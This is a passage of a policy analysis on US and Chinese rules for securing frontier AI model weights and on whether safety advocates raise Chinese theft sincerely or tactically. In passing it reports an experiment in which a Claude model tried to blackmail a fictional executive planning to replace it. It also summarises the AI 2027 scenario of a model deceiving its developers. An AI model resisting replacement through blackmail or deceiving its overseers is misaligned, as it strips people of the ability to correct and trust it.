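Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, in the same week as the export rule. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), opens with the argument that building AI data centres in the United States would help "prevent adversaries from gaining access to, and using, powerful future systems" against the country's military and national security. The phrase again covers both access and use. The order named neither these adversaries nor the competitors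 it described a few lines later as "racing to take the lead".

The order required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build data centres for frontier models. Each lease had to require the company to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, to protect property "including AI model weights" that it developed, used or stored at the site or in the course of work there. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify the applicable standards in consultation with defence and intelligence officials.

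Lessees would also have had to agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating their models for national-security risks. They would have had to report their investors, and the two departments could have required them to exclude any investor on security grounds. The power to exclude investors was probably a precaution against foreign influence, while officials may have wanted the evaluations because they feared what the models could do.

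Biden's order would have placed a firmer duty than California's on companies that signed leases, because the government would have chosen the standard. Unlike the export rule, it would have covered weights inside the United States. But it applied only to companies that wanted federal land, and the departments were to select the winners by 30 June 2025. On 23 July, Trump revoked it in an order on faster permits for data centres, according to Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025).

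### The test case under the federal instruments

Suppose the foreign intelligence service had copied the developer's unreleased weights while these rules and orders were in force and Commerce was enforcing the export rule.

| Instrument | Duty to keep the service out | Duty to tell the government |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | None | Arguably yes, to the Commerce Department |
| AI Diffusion Rule, weights on American servers | None | None |
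| AI Diffusion Rule, weights stored abroad under the exemption | Specified security measures | Would depend on the security conditions |
| Executive Order 14141 | Standards in the lease, on federal sites only | Would depend on those standards |

Executive Order 14110 is included here because of the word "possession." The order required companies to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about the ownership and possession of model weights. A foreign intelligence service that stole a copy would possess the weights, so a developer that knew of the theft and kept reporting that it alone held them would have been misleading the government. The developer could have argued, however, that the order meant only lawful possession.

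Under the export rule, a foreign intelligence service that stole model weights would have been the unlicensed exporter, and American prosecutors could rarely reach it. The rule would have mattered more for theft by an employee, who could have committed a federal offence by sending the weights to Beijing without a licence, even if the developer's security was lax and the employee was authorised to see the file.

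The US federal government said the most about foreign thieves but placed almost no duty on developers to keep them out of their American data centres. The EU's Code, which did not mention China, required its signatories to encrypt their weights and screen their staff.

### Recommendations and contracts after July 2025

On the day he revoked Biden's data-centre order, Trump released the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and must win it as it won the space race. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, counts more than 90 proposed federal actions.

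The plan assigns tasks to government agencies and does not legally bind developers. Its opening argument, about America's lead, could support guarding models from China, but it can also support removing duties that slow developers down. The administration also used it in this second way. Its order of the same day eased the regulatory burden on data centres and revoked Biden's order, ending the planned lease terms on weights.

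Congress instead used defense contracts in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to write a framework of physical and cyber security for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and to put the requirements into its contracts. The section can bind developers that sell to the department but places no duty on others, however powerful their models. This limit also makes it poor evidence for either main argument, since any buyer of military software would want its supplier to protect the software from spies, saboteurs and criminals.

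The Commerce Department added a narrow control on weights in January 2026, when it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case. According to National Law Review, cloud companies receiving the chips had to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. The control addressed who might obtain models trained on lawfully sold American hardware, not theft.

### The June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models

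On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Its unpublished letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use them. National Law Review reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners". Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards. In late July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions.

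The letter went well beyond the Diffusion Rule. The bureau's January 2025 rule covered model weights but not access to models over the internet. The June 2026 letter required Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, including those in allied countries, even if the weights stayed on its servers. Officials were now trying to control what a model could do for its users, which securing the weights could not achieve.

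Commerce did not publish its reasons, so outsiders have had to infer them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the episode as an attempt to limit access by adversaries such as China to models known for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. That account again combines concern about who uses a model with concern about what it is used for. The reported legal basis included controls aimed at foreign military intelligence, which suggests a concern about states. The additional safeguards on Fable suggest a concern about use, because safeguards limit what every user can do and would be an odd remedy if the only worry was that a Chinese company had an account.

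A separate order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, set up voluntary government oversight of the most advanced models. The Congressional Research Service notes that it does not require licensing. Within one month, the administration had asked developers to cooperate and had ordered one of them to cut off its foreign customers.

By July attention in Washington had moved to rivals' distillation of American models, which requires only customer accounts, not access to the weights. The Atlantic Council adds that OpenAI and Google had reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which export law allowed. If Chinese firms can gain much of a model's ability through such accounts, weight security protects less of America's lead than proponents of the Chinese-theft argument assume. Weight security is more useful against a terrorist group, which would find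 it much harder to train a working model on millions of answers.

### China's proposal to restrict its own weights

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on Chinese frontier models. Announcement No. 48, which ChinaTalk (2026) analyses in detail, would add 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

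- training with at least 10^26 operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, which could be overall performance, safety or even how much people use the model

The first figure is the one in Biden's 2023 order, and the commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice. It would have covered no models at first, because as of 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have passed it. The largest had used roughly a fifth as much computing. The second test matters more, because Chinese developers are short of chips and tend to build models with very many parameters, only a few of which are used at a time. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had passed two trillion parameters.

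The draft also covers source code, architecture, training methods and important versions saved during training. The Diffusion Rule covered none of these, and the EU's chairs dropped similar items from their final text. A government that wants to keep rivals from catching up would include them, which fits ChinaTalk's view that the controls on frontier models are mainly about intellectual property. That aim is not fully separate from security, since Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

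The ministries allowed a month for comments on the draft but required exporters to start registering any transfer of the listed technologies immediately. It was unclear whether publishing weights on the internet would count as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open-weight releases, but the ministries said that technology already in the public domain would not be covered. A developer with a large model nearly ready therefore had a reason to publish it quickly.

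The American case for guarding weights depends partly on whether China keeps releasing its own. Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, and American government evaluators judged one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the most capable in the world when it appeared in June. If Beijing kept the next generation closed, open-weight models would fall further behind American closed models, and a terrorist or criminal would have more to gain by stealing an American model.

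## What supporters and opponents of these laws said about China to federal audiences

Supporters of SB 53 did not mention China in their letters to California's legislators, while federal officials repeatedly wrote about foreign adversaries. One possible explanation is that AI safety advocates bring up Chinese theft only with audiences it persuades. On this view, they want security requirements because they fear misuse or loss of control, and in Washington they talk about spies because members of Congress worry about them.

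This claim about tactics implies that advocates will stress stolen weights most to the officials most worried about China, and that they will use the danger to ask for binding security rules. Both predictions can be checked against what Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Future of Life Institute wrote, because all three took positions on state legislation and also addressed the federal government.

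### Three texts about stolen models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI that could do an AI researcher's work might arrive by 2027, and that the leading companies guarded their secrets about as well as ordinary start-ups, so China could steal the results. He considered the theft of methods more urgent than the theft of weights, because a stolen model soon goes out of date while methods would help a rival build the next one. He asked for isolated data centres, vetted staff and, eventually, a project run with the government. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on Trump's AI Action Plan a year later, cited him for the claim that AI companies could not keep their weights and methods from China.

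*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper about rivalry with China, is often read alongside Aschenbrenner's essays but gives a different reason for guarding weights. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expected great powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that came close to giving one of them dominance. They wanted governments to secure weights mainly to prevent catastrophic misuse by keeping dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

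*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives the most vivid account of a theft. Chinese spies copy the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. Because the American lead is so small, officials and executives are reluctant to slow down when a later model shows signs of deceiving its developers. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario is a forecast and contains no formal requests, but a reader could easily conclude that better security would give the United States more time.

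Aschenbrenner also wanted a safe lead partly so that American developers would have time to pause and make their systems controllable. His essays and *AI 2027* therefore connect Chinese theft with loss of control. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI can sincerely worry about Chinese spies, because a theft may leave too little time for safety work. This makes it harder to show that an advocate who mentions China is hiding another concern.

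### Anthropic's changing emphasis

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's official collection, *Comments Received in Response to*. Anthropic (2025) responded on 6 March, with one section on the security of American AI developers. The company warned that the theft of a single frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime", because the thief would get the benefit of restricted chips. This is the Chinese-theft argument, although the section referred to "certain nations" rather than naming China.

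Anthropic made the misuse argument to the same officials. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become concerningly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It wanted the government to build the capacity to test for such abilities, and said developers should have to run tests if the evidence showed critical risks.

On weight security, however, Anthropic asked mostly for government help. It wanted warnings to developers from intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for developers' staff, and technical standards for data centres and for encryption that protects weights while a model is running. It also wanted the government to encourage stronger security through its own purchasing. Anthropic did not ask for a security duty on every frontier developer, though the claim about tactics suggests it would have.

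Anthropic warned about a theft that its own policy did not require it to prevent, since its ASL-3 standard excluded targeted operations by states. A company that cannot keep out an intelligence service by itself has good reason to ask its government for help, though a critic could still find the warning odd. The request is consistent with RAND's 2024 finding that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

Over the following months Anthropic spoke more about China and less about stolen weights. Axios (2025) reported in March that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Jack Clark, planned to meet the House committee on China and other members of Congress to press for stronger export controls and a firm stance on China.

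Clark argued in his 25 June testimony to the China committee (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025) that the United States had to win the race to build powerful AI and also make it safe. He called AI "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem", and described an experiment in which a Claude model tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. He mentioned weights only in one clause of the written addendum, which recommended export restrictions on some of them.

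After the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens asked Clark which loopholes in the controls on chips and weights most needed closing. In his reply of 10 September, Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, cited the government's decision to license Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China and the smuggling of chips through third countries. He did not mention weights in that answer. The next day, a committee in Sacramento considered the analysis that reproduced Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53. That letter did not mention weights either.

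Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that access to advanced chips and the machines that make them was the most significant factor the United States could control (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). His four recommendations covered chips, chipmaking machines, remote access to computing and models, and voluntary standards among allies. None dealt with the theft of weights. He described how a group backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, but that operation did not require stealing a model.

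By April 2026 the House committee was hearing about distillation. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, included Anthropic's report on the practice in his evidence.

This record counts against the claim about tactics. The China committee was the most promising audience in Washington for a warning about stolen weights, but Anthropic spent most of its time there on chips and safety testing. It used the rivalry with China to win support for policies it wanted, but weight security was a small part of those policies.

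Transparency rules are a better example of a message that changed with the audience. In California, Anthropic supported them because they would formalize what developers already did and discourage rivals from cutting back. For a national audience, the company added a patriotic reason. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called transparency standards and strict export controls crucial for "securing American AI leadership". Amodei was still making the earlier argument as well, saying that a federal standard would "codify what many major developers are already doing".

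### ARI and the Future of Life Institute

In its response to the White House on 14 March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) was more direct about spies, asking for intelligence agencies to help AI companies defend their weights and research secrets against state-backed hackers. It wanted the agencies to carry out simulated attacks on the companies' systems. Participation would be voluntary for most developers, but required for defence and other sensitive contracts and for any company that leased a federal site.

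These requests were the third of ARI's four groups of national security proposals. The first was about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and ARI introduced all four by warning about terrorists as well as hostile regimes. To support the claim that companies' defences were "woefully inadequate", ARI cited an August 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees. It was therefore using evidence from a dispute over a state safety bill to argue for a federal programme against foreign spies. ARI may have been reusing an old complaint for a new audience, but weak security is a problem whether or not the thief is a foreign spy.

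Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) left China out when it later argued for a stronger federal law. In its November 2025 memo on SB 53, ARI objected that a company could comply with the law while saying that it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. ARI presented the RAISE Act, which then still required reasonable cybersecurity protections, as a better model, and defended stronger rules by citing weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime and loss of control. If ARI saw Chinese theft mainly as a way to win requirements, it would probably have used that argument here.

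The Future of Life Institute also nearly fits the claim. One of the six proposals in its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) would give AI companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if they took verifiable security measures "to prevent foreign theft". Another would put export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exemption for open-weight ones. The institute wanted to stop adversaries from getting these models for free, but its first example of the harm was terrorists building a bioweapon.

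Jason Van Beek, who wrote the submission for a Republican White House, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, now the Republican leader in the Senate. The submission's first proposal, a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control, appears under a heading about protecting the presidency from a loss of power. Another proposal is for the administration to consult the White House Faith Office on AI.

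The institute plainly chose this language for its readers, but that does not show it doubted what it wrote. Its fear of losing control of AI is long-standing and public, and it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models. If it could present that sincere fear as a threat to the presidency, it could also present a sincere concern about security as a matter of foreign theft.

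The claim cannot yet be tested on Encode and Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors. Testing it would require a federal submission or testimony on weight theft from each group, to compare with the case they made in California.

### China as a reason for fewer rules

Opponents of state safety laws argued that regulation would slow American developers and let Chinese ones overtake them. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him and replies that China keeps up partly by using American chips, so tighter chip controls could give developers more time to work on safety.

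In April 2025, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, complained that companies were presenting any government action as "surrender to China" (Brakel 2025, *The White House AI Action Plan*). He said many companies had warned the White House about a "fragmented regulatory environment", which he took to mean that they wanted Congress to override state laws. He mentioned SB 1047 as the kind of meaningful state action they hoped to prevent. Brakel was a campaigner describing his opponents in a short talk, and he did not quote their submissions. He included Anthropic among the companies, five months before it endorsed SB 53.

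The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to compromise critical infrastructure. In the same submission, OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic also criticized DeepSeek in its submission, but mainly because the company's R1 model answered most questions about making biological weapons.

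Leading the Future, a political campaign group funded partly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores's run for Congress. It argued that his RAISE Act would help China win the race for leadership in AI.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, which had opposed the RAISE Act, told a House committee in April 2025 that export controls would not "bottle up all Chinese AI advances", according to The Washington Times (2025). *Adam Thierer Testimony* described a run of strong models from Chinese companies, including one from Tencent that beat some American models on many tests. If China can advance this quickly on its own, guarding American weights will also do less to preserve the American lead.

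The Trump administration used the race with China as a reason to limit state regulation. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* explains that the plan directed the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its powers, which could lead to an attempt to override those rules. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws opened by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy.

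The argument about the race with China is weaker against weight security than against most other duties. Audits and reports take developers' time without making a lead harder to copy. Securing weights also takes time and money, but it helps protect the lead from theft. A member of Congress who believed everything opponents said about the race would therefore have a reason to keep a state law's security clause while removing the rest. Opponents can answer that companies already have strong incentives to protect their models, so a legal duty adds only paperwork.

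Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, rejected that answer. He thought Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting American AI companies, which still operated like ordinary technology firms. He respected Amodei's proposal for transparency rules but judged that disclosure could not keep out a determined state. He wanted military-grade security, and warned that secure data centres and supply chains would take years to build. California's law and the measures that Anthropic and ARI requested would hardly satisfy him, because his main concern was Chinese theft.

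### What a change of message can prove

The supporters' message changed between the state capitals and Washington, but this is weak evidence that they were being tactical rather than sincere. Even advocates who believed both arguments would choose the one that interested their audience. In addition, only federal agencies can license exports, share classified intelligence or grant security clearances, so advocates who wanted these things had to ask for them in Washington and had little reason to mention them in Sacramento.

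Advocates' private statements would be stronger evidence. An internal memo telling staff to raise Chinese theft with Republicans, written by someone who thought the danger small, would strongly support the claim, as would an admission by a former employee. Submissions and testimony cannot settle the question because their purpose is to persuade.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI could cause human extinction, has openly described a mild form of the practice, in which it offers other reasons to officials who do not share its main fear. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that its proposals, which included maintaining American technological leadership and coordinating with China, would strengthen American policy whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction.

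*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for federal licensing of frontier models, is similarly open about theft being only part of its case. It treats the danger of theft as a reason to regulate from early development onwards, with officials checking a developer's security before training begins, but it also lists bioweapons and loss of control as dangers.

Some evidence about private lobbying has become public, but it concerns open-weight models, not stolen weights. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying in 2026 to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI had signed a public letter opposing regulation of open-weight models. Such a gap between public and private positions can be evidence of insincerity, but the likeliest motive here is commercial, since both companies face price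 pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

Sacks accused Anthropic of such a motive in July 2026. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports his claim that the company was lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors. Amodei denied this and wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He said he worried about open-weight models because developers cannot easily monitor them or add safeguards, and he wanted compulsory testing for closed models as well. Such testing would burden Anthropic too, which gives his reply some weight. But a company can lobby for restrictions without wanting a ban, so his denial does not contradict the *Times* report.

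Companies may call for restrictions out of both concern for safety and commercial interest. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' views on AI safety were "very genuinely held". He also thought that companies losing ground to cheap rivals had a conflict of interest when they called for restrictions.

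An action that loses a company money is better evidence of what it believes than its testimony. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were in China, and Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had put national security ahead of near-term profit. The company did give up paying customers, but the decision was also partly in its own interest because it made distillation harder for its Chinese rivals.

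Some people concerned about AI safety dislike the emphasis on China. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the June 2025 hearing at which Clark testified, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to "way too much obsession with 'beat China'" but was pleased that members had also asked about loss of control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the China committee's senior Democrat, had opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning about a rogue army of machines. At least some members were therefore willing to discuss loss of control, the safety advocates' main fear, without bringing up espionage.

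Humans First, a newer group, fits the pattern better because it led with espionage although its aims are much wider. It campaigns for safety rules and local control over AI, and in October 2026 its chair, Amy Kremer, called foreign nationals' access to AI companies a national security threat. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports her warning that outsiders could learn a company's secrets without stealing a whole model. Kremer may still have been sincere. An OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia had just been arrested, and prosecutors alleged that the engineer had hidden a recorder in a conference room.

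The public evidence shows that advocates choose their arguments to suit their listeners, but not that Anthropic, ARI or the Future of Life Institute privately doubted the danger of Chinese theft. Anthropic and ARI proposed attaching security conditions to government contracts, ARI also proposed attaching them to leases of federal sites, and the Future of Life Institute proposed attaching them to privileged access to the grid. A company could decline any of these benefits.
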